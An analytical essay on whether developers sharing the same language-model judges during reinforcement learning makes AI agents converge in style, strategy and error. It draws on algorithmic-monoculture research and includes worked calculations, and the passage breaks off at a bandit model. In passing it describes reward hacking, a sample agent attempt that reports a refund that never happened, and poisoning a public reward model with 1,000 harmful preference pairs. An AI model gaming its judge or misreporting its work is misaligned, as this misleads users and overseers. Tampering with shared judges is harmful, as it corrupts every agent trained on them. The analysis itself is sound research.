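# Do Shared Language-Model Judges Make AI Agents Behave Alike?

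## How language-model judges came to train agents

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system. Developers use judges to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones by reinforcing the behaviour that judges score highly. They train both chat models and agents this way. Agents are language models that work through a task over many steps by searching the web, editing code or operating other software.

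Building a capable judge takes much more effort than using an existing one, so developers who have no contact with each other can end up training their agents against the same judge. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the agents alike and whether it would matter if it did. Some see a shared judge as a single point of failure, while others see it as a harmless or even helpful common standard. Some suspect that the agents would grow alike anyway because developers train them on the same data. All of these views depend on how a judge's scores affect a model during training.

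### From a score to a changed model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs or actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task several times, the judge scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems.

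Take an imaginary agent that has to find out why a customer's refund failed and write to the customer. It makes four attempts, and a judge scores them from 0 to 9. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an "advantage" $A_i$ by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

| Attempt | Score | Advantage | Score with a bonus for headings | Advantage |
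|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks the payment log and explains the fault | 8 | +1.18 | 8 | +0.72 |
| B: gives a thinner explanation under neat headings | 6 | +0.39 | 9 | +1.04 |
| C: apologises and promises to look into it | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.24 |
| D: reports a refund that never happened | 1 | −1.57 | 1 | −1.53 |

The first set of scores has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.55. The algorithm assigns each attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt, so it raises the probability of everything in A, including any clumsy greeting, and lowers that of everything in D. A clipping rule limits the size of each update.

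Only score differences within the group count, so a judge that added two points to all four attempts would change nothing. But if the judge gives B three extra points for its headings, B overtakes A, and C falls below the group average even though its own score is unchanged. Over thousands of tasks, using headings becomes a habit, and every developer who uses that judge rewards them with the same three points.

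GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, its version before reinforcement learning. Some recent recipes drop the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out because they saw no performance gain from it. Without it, no term in the objective keeps a policy near its own starting point, which is one reason to wonder whether policies with different starting points could become more alike.

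When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the model has no differences to learn from. This happens often when a program marks answers right or wrong, but seldom when a judge scores them. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They trained an experimental model for Indian languages on a mixture of 70% judge-scored prompts and 30% automatically checked ones. Between 35% and 49% of the checked groups dropped out because their scores were identical, but none of the judged groups did, which raised the judge's share of the training signal to roughly 80%. A judge's influence can therefore be larger than its share of the prompts.

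### From human raters to rubrics

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons, meaning a model that outputs a numerical score for a response. The reward model then does the scoring during training, since no team of people could keep up. (In what follows, "judge" covers reward models too, except where the difference matters.)

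*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some human raters with a language model. People still compared responses for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the language model answered a multiple-choice question about which of two responses was better. The researchers trained their preference model on both the human and machine labels and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Cost explains much of the later shift to AI feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI feedback as much cheaper and easier to scale than human feedback, and reports that early studies found it about as good or better on benchmarks.

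Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, went further by using no trained reward model. They gave GPT-3 a description of a task, a user's goal and the outcome of one episode of play, then asked whether the outcome satisfied the goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In one experiment, agents played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The agent had to learn to refuse whenever its user would get less than, say, 30%. Kwon and colleagues also trained agents on simple matrix games and a negotiation task. Across the experiments, their agents matched the user's goal more accurately than the baselines, by 35% on average.

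A side result is more relevant to the question of sharing. In the Ultimatum Game, the trained agents' accuracy tracked the accuracy of GPT-3's labels. When the researchers removed the explanation from the single example they gave GPT-3, label accuracy fell by about 32% on average and agent accuracy by about 29%. These were tiny agents in a one-step game, so the two drops probably wouldn't match as closely in large models. Still, the result is an early measurement of an agent inheriting its judge's mistakes.

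Mathematics and coding often need no judge because a program can check the answer or run the tests, but research reports, advice and most office work can't be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate a computer screen, describes language models as general-purpose reward functions for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. A popular refinement is the rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the list from a reference answer and sort the items into essential, important, optional and "pitfall". Two developers may therefore use the same model to write their criteria even if they use different judges.

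*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true divided by the total of the positive weights. A response that meets an essential criterion with weight 5 and an optional one with weight 1, but also commits a fault with weight −2, earns (5 + 1 − 2) / 6, or about 0.67.

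When agents are trained, the rubric score is often only part of the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to research a question and write a report. Half of its reward is the rubric score, and the other half covers format, citations and use of the search tool. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks was a standard stage of post-training by November 2026. Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

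### Three ways to share a judge

Developers share a judge most directly when they use the same model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes prompting Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score answers against a reference answer, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) tests the same model as a source of reward. Even then, the sharing is partial, because developers write their own prompts and a reference answer leaves less room for the judge's preferences than an open request for a score does.

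Developers can also share a judge without running it, by training on preference data that one model labelled. The usual example is UltraFeedback, which *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists among the large datasets of AI feedback. GPT-4 labelled it in 2023, so anyone who trains on those labels today is training on GPT-4's choices.

Finally, developers can train their own judges to imitate a stronger model. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b score responses, trained a series of smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores, and used the judges to train policies from three different base models. Raj and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash label about 98,000 pairs of responses, used the labels to train a judge based on Google's Gemma 4, and then used that judge to train a model derived from one of NVIDIA's. If several developers imitated the same model, an outsider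 who knew only that each had built its own judge would not know that the judges shared a source.

However, judges trained to imitate the same teacher's labels do not necessarily give the same rewards. Liu and colleagues found that such judges produced very different policies depending on whether they reasoned before scoring.

### Which judges developers disclose

Nobody seems to have published a count of which judges developers use. There are only scattered disclosures, mostly from developers who publish their training recipes, and these aren't enough to estimate what percentage of the industry uses a given judge.

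Several of the judges used to train agents are Qwen models or were built from them. NVIDIA built the judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) by training Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking on preference data that included human comparisons, and used the same base model and judge-training framework for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). *Think with Extra-Image* (2026), on an agent that maps farmland, uses Qwen3-32B to score the agent's reasoning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes its reward from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model built on Qwen3, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses the same model to label preferences. These last two papers are the clearest case of separate projects using one judge with identical weights. The two Nemotron models are weaker evidence of sharing across projects because they come from one company.

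Developers have an obvious reason to choose the same judges, because a stronger judge can produce a better model. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, and compared two sizes of judge. Adding a small Qwen judge raised the score for overall resemblance from 78.6 to 82.6 but lowered the score for low-level detail from 84.8 to 81.0. With a judge ten times larger, the scores were 83.7 for resemblance and 84.3 for detail. Results like these encourage developers to use the strongest judge they can afford to run, and there are only a few of those at any given time.

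Some developers instead use no outside judge. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, a copy of the policy compares the policy's own attempts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does something similar for software agents and checks the self-judgments against those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (1 is perfect), stayed around 0.6 to 0.7, with some decline late in training.

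From these disclosures, judge use among open developers appears fairly concentrated, and it centers more on one family of downloadable models, Qwen, than on the closed frontier systems that people usually worry about. But Qwen can also influence other models without acting as a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) builds preference pairs by treating an answer from a large Qwen3 model as better than one from a very small Qwen3 model, with no judge choosing between them. Motif, a developer with its own tokenizer and architecture, drew its fine-tuning data mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, according to *Motif 3* (2026). If such models turn out alike, a shared judge is only one possible cause.

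### What "alike" can mean

Convergence here means that separately trained agents become more alike, and they can do so in style, in strategy or in error.

Style is how an agent words its answers. After Raj and colleagues trained their model against their judge, the model answered extraction questions in a sentence instead of a bare phrase, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. Its answers still contained the right phrase about as often as before. If ten developers used that judge, their agents might all pick up the same habit, which would be irritating but mostly harmless.

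An agent's strategy is how it goes about a task. The judge in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares two software fixes that both pass every test and is told to pick the one with the more efficient and better-grounded strategy. If many developers used the same judge, they would all be rewarding one strategy where several succeed. Training environments can shape strategy too. An earlier version of Raj and colleagues' model learned to make only one tool call per turn, which they attribute to an environment that answered every call before the next could begin.

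Agents converge in error when they fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. If two agents each fail on 20% of tasks, independently, they both fail on 4%. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used GPT-4o to grade factual answers during training, warns that weaker judges may pass very long wrong answers as correct. If two companies trained agents on such a judge, the agents could learn to pad the same wrong answers. Convergence in error is what most concerns critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share components.

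All of this is separate from diversity collapse, the narrowing of one model's outputs during training. Suppose model 1 splits its attempts evenly between approaches P and Q, and model 2 splits its attempts evenly between R and S, so an attempt from one model never matches an attempt from the other. If training moves model 1 entirely to P and model 2 entirely to R, both have collapsed, but they are no more alike than before. If instead model 1 stays the same and model 2 moves to an even split between P and Q, neither has narrowed, but attempts from the two models now match half the time.

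Studies that sample a single model before and after training measure only the first of these changes, because measuring convergence requires at least two models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) provides data for both comparisons, with stories from eight models by six developers and from four successive training stages of one small OLMo model. Its only language-model judge is GPT-5, so its measurement of sameness also depends on a single judge.

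## The case against a shared judge

The case against sharing is older than language-model judges. Computer scientists, philosophers and legal scholars developed it for hiring and lending, where many companies buy screening software from the same few vendors. (One vendor, HireVue, counted 700 companies as customers in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.) The familiar worry is that a shared algorithm can fail everywhere at once, just as one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even in ordinary conditions, and even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

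### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms can't see it and can only rank candidates with some error. Each firm uses either a private ranking from its own human evaluators or a public ranking from an algorithm. The private rankings are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The public ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total value of the people they hire.

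Three candidates are enough to show what can go wrong. The numbers below are an illustration rather than Kleinberg and Raghavan's own, but they follow from a standard ranking model that the paper uses, the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. Suppose the candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the factor is 2 for private rankings and 2.2 for the public one. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the public ranking does so 60% of the time. Before a firm knows whether it will hire first or second, it can expect a hire of this value:

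| | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the public ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the public ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the public ranking whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then expects a hire worth 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 it would expect if both used their private rankings. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% under private rankings, even though the public ranking is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

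The loss comes from the second firm's hire. If that firm uses the public ranking, it gets the ranking's runner-up, and any mistake that misled the first firm misleads it too. With a private ranking, it assesses the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee with two posts to fill. It can appoint the top two candidates from today's ranking, or appoint only the top one and rank the others from scratch tomorrow. In many ranking models, ranking again leads to a better second appointment.

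Their theorem rests on two conditions. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the values of the top two candidates in $\pi$. A "preference for the first position" means that

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0,$$

so a ranking's favourite is worth more on average than its runner-up even when an equally good ranking has a different favourite. A "preference for weaker competition" means that a firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking.

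The proof starts with a public ranking that is no more accurate than the firms' private ones. If a firm's rival uses the public ranking, the firm prefers its own, because of the preference for the first position. As the public ranking becomes more accurate, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, sharing the public ranking with the rival is worth as much to the firm as using a private ranking while the rival uses the more accurate public one. Because of the preference for weaker competition, both options are worth less than using a private ranking against a rival who also uses a private one. Both firms would therefore gain if both switched to private rankings. If the public ranking then becomes slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both would still be better off if both used private rankings.

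This argument works only for a limited range of accuracies. In the illustration, the factor for the public ranking has to lie between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion, and both firms are better off sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, and for three candidates when the errors follow a normal or Laplace distribution. With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, a firm can do better by copying its rival. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking of given accuracy causes no loss. The losses they calculate are mostly small. One case with three candidates has a loss of about 4%, and in a case with three firms, each firm gets .551 instead of .552. They also construct cases in which welfare falls below zero. The theorem shows that ordinary sharing can do harm, but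 not how often it does. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that people may fail to notice a small, steady loss, since no shock draws attention to it.

### Failing the same person everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan examine the harm to firms, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the harm to applicants. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers whose systems share parts, such as training data or an underlying model, will fail the same people more often.

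To test it, they needed a measure that would not simply go up whenever systems were inaccurate, since ten bad systems will often fail the same person by accident. For $k$ systems, they divide the observed rate of failure by all of them by the rate to be expected if failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails a person})}$$

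For example, two systems might each fail two people out of four. If they fail the same two, the observed rate of common failures is 0.5 and the expected rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so $H$ is 2. If they have no failures in common, $H$ is 0. A value of 1 means that common failures are as frequent as expected by chance.

In their first experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained small models on German credit records, US census data and law-school records. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all trained on the same sample of people or each trained on a separate sample from the same source. Sharing the sample raised $H$, with some exceptions, across all three datasets and four types of model. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.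 In the census data, homogenization was greater for individuals than for racial groups, where $H$ stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

The results for shared foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) were mixed. For images, Bommasani and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on celebrity photographs with models adapted from one foundation model, CLIP. The hypothesis was that the models trained from scratch would have the fewest failures in common, but they had the most. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. For text, they compared ways of adapting the language model RoBERTa. Freezing the model and training only a classifier on top produced the most homogeneous failures, as they had predicted.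 But a method that changed only 0.08% of the parameters produced failures about as homogeneous as those of a method that could change them all. How much systems share is therefore a poor guide to how much they fail together. A shared component may even reduce common failures if it corrects a mistake that each system would otherwise have learned from the same narrow data.

The measure also depends on what counts as chance. Suppose two agents have nothing in common, and each fails 5% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, each agent fails 20% overall, so the formula predicts that both will fail on 4%. They will in fact both fail on 6.25%, which makes $H$ about 1.6 although neither has influenced the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that allowing for question difficulty in data on language models removed much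 of the apparent excess agreement, and for some pairs of models made it slightly negative. It also found that if an analyst estimates difficulty from a set of very similar models, questions that all of them get wrong will look hard, and real monoculture will disappear from the results.

### When an arbitrary rule is everywhere

A high value of $H$ does not explain why common failure is wrong. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, supply a moral argument, and it begins with a concession. Suppose a lender's software rejects everyone who went to a certain college, because the few graduates in its training data happened to default. The rule is arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't serve even the lender's own aims. Creel and Hellman nevertheless think that the lender does the applicants no wrong, since nobody owes it to strangers to pursue their own profit efficiently. (Racial discrimination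 is wrong for other reasons, and would be wrong even if it were profitable.)

The verdict changes with scale. An applicant rejected under one lender's odd rule can try another lender. If every lender applies the same rule, she cannot get credit at all, and a harm that large needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, whereas a rule that predicts defaults has at least a weak one, which may deserve some weight without being sufficient.

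Creel and Hellman expect machine learning to produce such rules regularly, because models pick up accidental patterns. One system appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which a portable scanner printed on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance and have their scans taken on that machine. Even if rival companies use different vendors, their models can learn the same accidental pattern from the same public training data. Creel and Hellman propose breaking up the uniformity. If several models are about equally accurate but reject different qualified people, an employer can pick one at random for each decision, which gives everyone some chance with little loss to the employer.

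*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes this argument. It argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms rank them. Raghavan also helped develop the hiring model.

### From job applicants to agents' behaviour

Unlike hiring algorithms, which choose among people, a judge changes the agents it scores. Several recent works make part of the argument that sharing a judge could make agents behave alike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the worry about correlated failures to agents built on a few similar models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that even different base models may share "similar optimisation processes", such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns of a monoculture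 in which a few benchmarks determine what developers optimize for.

Two other papers concern judges directly. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six judges on agents' use of software tools and found that they failed in similar ways on hard queries. It warns of an "evaluation monoculture" that spreads the same blind spots from one pipeline to another, though it studied judges that evaluate agents rather than train them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) is closest to the training case. It points out that a flawed reward model is worse than a flawed chatbot because developers use it to train other models, and that projects reuse reward models with public weights.

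The rest of the argument is inference. It replaces the parts of the hiring story one by one:

| Hiring | Training agents | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Firms choose a ranking | Developers choose a judge | Inference |
| The public ranking is more accurate than private ones | A frontier model judges better than anything a developer could build alone | Inference, and not true of every task |
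| Every firm rejects a good candidate | No agent learns a useful behaviour | Inference; Kleinberg and Raghavan mention missed hit songs and entrepreneurs, but not behaviours |
| Every firm accepts a bad candidate | Every agent learns the same fault | Inference; *AgentJudgeBench* warns of common blind spots in evaluation |

Suppose the refund agent's best response to a vague complaint is to ask the customer one question before acting, but the judge gives higher scores to agents that act at once. Whenever a group of attempts includes both responses, training makes the agent less likely to ask. If ten developers use that judge, their agents may all stop asking, just as every firm may reject the same applicant. If the judge also fails to notice when an agent refunds the wrong order, all ten agents may learn to do that too. The second error is more likely to be discovered, because customers will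 complain about wrong refunds but are unlikely to notice that no agent asks the question.

Once one firm has hired the best candidate, no other firm can, but ten developers can all train their agents to use the best strategy. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring theorem therefore does not show that developers would do better with separate judges. It applies more naturally to people who use several agents. Someone who gives a task to a second agent after the first has failed is like the committee that meets again the next day, and gets less from the second attempt if training with the same judge gave both agents the same approach.

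This difference makes the incentives worse in one respect. In the hiring model, the firms themselves bear the loss, so they would have a reason to agree to stop. A developer who adopts the strongest available judge gets a better agent, while the faults that agents share largely harm users who rely on several agents to catch each other's mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that no single organization causes homogenization in hiring, and often none can fix it alone.

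It is not unjust in itself for every judge to mark down the same behaviour, so Creel and Hellman's moral objection applies only when the lack of that behaviour shuts out particular people. For example, if a shared judge gave low scores to replies in a certain dialect, speakers of that dialect might get poor service from every company's agent and have nowhere better to go.

Finally, a shared judge only makes some behaviour more likely, whereas a hiring ranking determines whom a firm hires. Developers who share a judge may still train on different tasks and from different starting models. An agent that never tries a behaviour can't earn a reward for it, even if the judge would have scored it highly. Bommasani and colleagues did not test shared rewards, but their mixed results are a reason not to assume that a given shared component has the predicted effect.

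### Ten developers and one fault

A simple calculation shows what the critics fear if these steps do hold. Ten developers each train an agent. There is a particular fault, such as refunding the wrong order, that any given judge has a 5% chance of being unable to recognize. Assume that an agent learns the fault if its judge can't recognize it, and otherwise does not. (This is different from a judge that overlooks the fault in 5% of attempts at random. Such a judge would still penalize it most of the time, and training would probably remove it.)

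With independent judges, the number of faulty agents, $N$, follows a binomial distribution. With one shared judge, $N$ is either 0 or 10. The expected number is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in both cases, but the variances differ:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(N) = 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.475$$

$$\text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(N) = 0.05 \times 10^2 - 0.5^2 = 4.75$$

| | Independent judges | One shared judge | Judges with a 10% chance of acting as one |
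|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty agents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.475 | 4.75 | 0.90 |
| Chance that no agent is faulty | 60% | 95% | 63% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 200 |

Sharing a judge leaves the average number of faulty agents unchanged but makes the variance ten times larger. Bommasani and colleagues' measure, $H$, rises from 1 to about 512 billion, mostly because its denominator, the probability that all ten systems would fail if their failures were independent, is so small.

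Whether the larger variance matters depends on how harm grows with the number of faulty agents. If ten faulty agents do exactly ten times as much damage as one, the expected damage is the same with shared or independent judges. The critics' case is strongest when one agent is supposed to back up another. If a company uses a second agent to check the first, and a fault gets through only when both agents have it, the chance of that is 0.25% with independent judges and 5% with a shared one. But the chance that at least one of the ten agents is faulty is 40% with independent judges and 5% with a shared one, so a shared judge is better if a single faulty agent would be as bad as ten.

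Real judges probably fall between the extremes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that separately built models often make similar mistakes. In the last column of the table, the judges act as a single judge with a probability of 10% and are otherwise independent, which gives any two of them a correlation of only 0.1. The variance only roughly doubles, but the chance that all ten agents are faulty rises from negligible to 1 in 200. Other kinds of dependence with the same correlation would give different odds, so pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how likely it is that all ten agents will be faulty.

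In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the same quantity for classifiers. If one model gets a certain case wrong with probability $q$, then $k$ models trained on independent samples all get it wrong with probability $q^k$. They ask how close a developer can come to that rate with only one dataset, and the answer depends on the source of the error. If the error comes from randomness in training, retraining with a new random seed can help. If the data contain no example of some rare group, retraining on the same data doesn't supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a common failure to $\gamma$ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$.

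A developer whose agent learned a fault by chance during training may get rid of it by training again. But if ten developers share a judge that can't detect the fault, retraining gives none of their agents a new reason to avoid it. Comparing the agents may not reveal the fault either. A faulty agent would usually stand out if the judges were independent, because most of the others would behave differently, but with a shared judge all ten would behave the same way. If the developers also used that judge for their final evaluations, the fault would pass again.

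The farmers' original worry would apply again if someone tampered with a shared judge. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports that, in one model family, training reward models on just 1,000 harmful preference pairs raised the rate at which they preferred harmful responses from 0% to between 86% and 97% across seven subjects outside the training data. Their general capability did not drop substantially, so a routine capability check might not reveal the change. If someone altered a popular public reward model in this way, every developer who downloaded it would train on inverted preferences.

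## The case for a shared judge

The fullest defence of monoculture also comes from hiring. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that some of the critics' objections fail outright, while the rest count mainly against crude forms of monoculture. They consider an extreme case, in which algorithms make every hiring decision and all firms follow the same ranking, because if that is fairly harmless, milder sharing probably is too. They are writing about firms that choose people, so each of their replies needs checking before it can be used to defend a judge that trains agents.

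### Who goes without a job

Hedden and Raghavan point out that a firm may still hire an applicant whom another firm rejected, even when both use the same ranked list, because once the first firm hires its top choice, the runner-up moves to the top. This weighs against critics' fear that a shared algorithm will reject the same applicant everywhere. Sharing would leave more people jobless if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score. But in that case separate algorithms would help only by creating more jobs, and there is no reason to expect them to do so.

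A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole social group. Suppose 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates. Under a shared ranking, a group of ten gets no jobs only if all ten are ranked at the bottom. Separate rankings can also exclude the group, even if not all 90 are biased against it, because a candidate who comes second on every list gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job under either system (2 of 6 possible cases under a shared ranking and 12 of 36 under separate ones).

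Knowing how biased the available algorithms are can help decide between a shared one and separate ones. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a group, while using separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, but using separate ones still might.

Critics can also argue that separate algorithms are fairer because they give more people a chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that conclusion. Suppose fairness required giving two unequally qualified candidates chances of 90% and 10%. A ranking that always picks the better candidate comes closer to that than a coin toss does. Separate algorithms also don't guarantee that different people miss out each year. Suppose two firms, each with one job, rank three candidates A, B, C and C, B, A. B goes jobless, and does so again if both firms reverse their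 rankings the next year. If the firms shared a ranking, reversing it would change who misses out.

### Gaming the evaluation

A shared algorithm also gives everyone the same test to game. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which gaming a test raises one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little, so gaming is most worthwhile when only one score counts. They reply that a candidate facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and game its test. An algorithm that averaged several scores would make gaming any one of them less worthwhile.

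The equivalent in training is reward hacking, in which an agent raises the judge's score without doing the job better. The reply works better here than in hiring, because an agent usually trains against only its own developer's judge. With ten separate judges, each of ten agents would still have one judge to exploit, and the pressure to exploit it would be just as strong. Sharing a judge affects whether the agents all learn the same trick. If they do, the damage spreads, but a developer who discovers the trick can warn the other nine.

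### How much sharing can cost

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms can bring more knowledge to a market than one algorithm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model depends on this, and so does a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg. In Peng and Garg's model, many firms with independent errors hire almost only the best candidates, if very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan answer that real errors are not independent. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data.

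They also point out that firms can choose whether to share. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, worked out how bad the result can be when they do. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the original hiring model.) Each firm picks a ranking from a menu of shared and private ones. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm gains by switching alone. The price of anarchy compares the best possible set of choices with the worst equilibrium:

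$$\frac{\text{total value of hires under the best set of choices}}{\text{total value of hires in the worst equilibrium}} \le 2$$

The proof starts with the candidates each firm would hire under the best set of choices. In the equilibrium, firms that moved earlier will have taken some of them. If the taken candidates account for at least half of the best total value, the equilibrium is also worth at least half, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in candidates still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use under the best set of choices, and on average it would do at least as well as hiring its available candidate from that set. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

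A bound of 2 is only slightly reassuring on its own, since it allows sharing to destroy up to half the value. But that is the worst case, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to build an artificial example to get close to it, in which the shared ranking always identifies the best candidate but orders everyone else at random. In ordinary cases, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated losses of a few percent at most.

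The bound also requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind. Common models of random error satisfy this condition, but a biased ranking may not. If rankings can be wrong in any way at all, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For milder bias, Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound of

$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2},$$

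where the correct order of any two candidates is at least $1-\delta$ times as likely as the wrong one. If the correct order can be only half as likely, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the bound rises from 2 to 5. This matters for language-model judges, because a judge that prefers long wrong answers to short right ones violates the original condition.

### Pooling many opinions

Sharing an algorithm need not mean relying on one opinion. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market of 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate of a candidate's value had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

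- In ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate.
- In polyculture, each firm made its own estimate.
- In pooled monoculture, all firms shared the average of the estimates that the separate firms would have made.

The pooled system hired the best people, polyculture came close behind, and ordinary monoculture did worst. This order held for every number of firms tested, whether firms hired in turn or each filled ten posts at the same time. Pooling helps because averaging cancels independent errors. With ten firms, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a single estimate. Polyculture has the same ten estimates, but each firm acts on only one.

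In the earlier calculation about ten developers, each judge has a 5% chance of being unable to recognize a certain fault. Suppose the developers instead pool three independent judges into a shared panel and follow the majority. The panel misses the fault only if at least two judges do, and the probability of that is about 0.7%. The expected number of faulty agents falls from 0.5 under separate judges to 0.07, and the chance that at least one agent is faulty falls from 40% to 0.7%. But when the panel does miss the fault, all ten agents learn it, so there is no unaffected agent to fall back on.

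Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is practical in hiring. Someone would have to collect every firm's data and rebuild its models, and pooling the views of human managers would mean asking all of them, which defeats the purpose of using an algorithm. Language models are easier to pool because a developer can query several by using more computation, but only tests of such panels can show how much the models' overlapping errors limit the gain. Developers mostly name a single judge in their published recipes, so few of them appear to use the panels on which the best version of this defence depends.

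### When nobody tries the better option

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. They study it with a standard problem called a "multi-armed bandit". People arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and otherwise pays 0. Everyone starts with the same few sample results and then picks whichever option has the higher average so far. They are "greedy", meaning they never try a worse-looking option just to learn about it.

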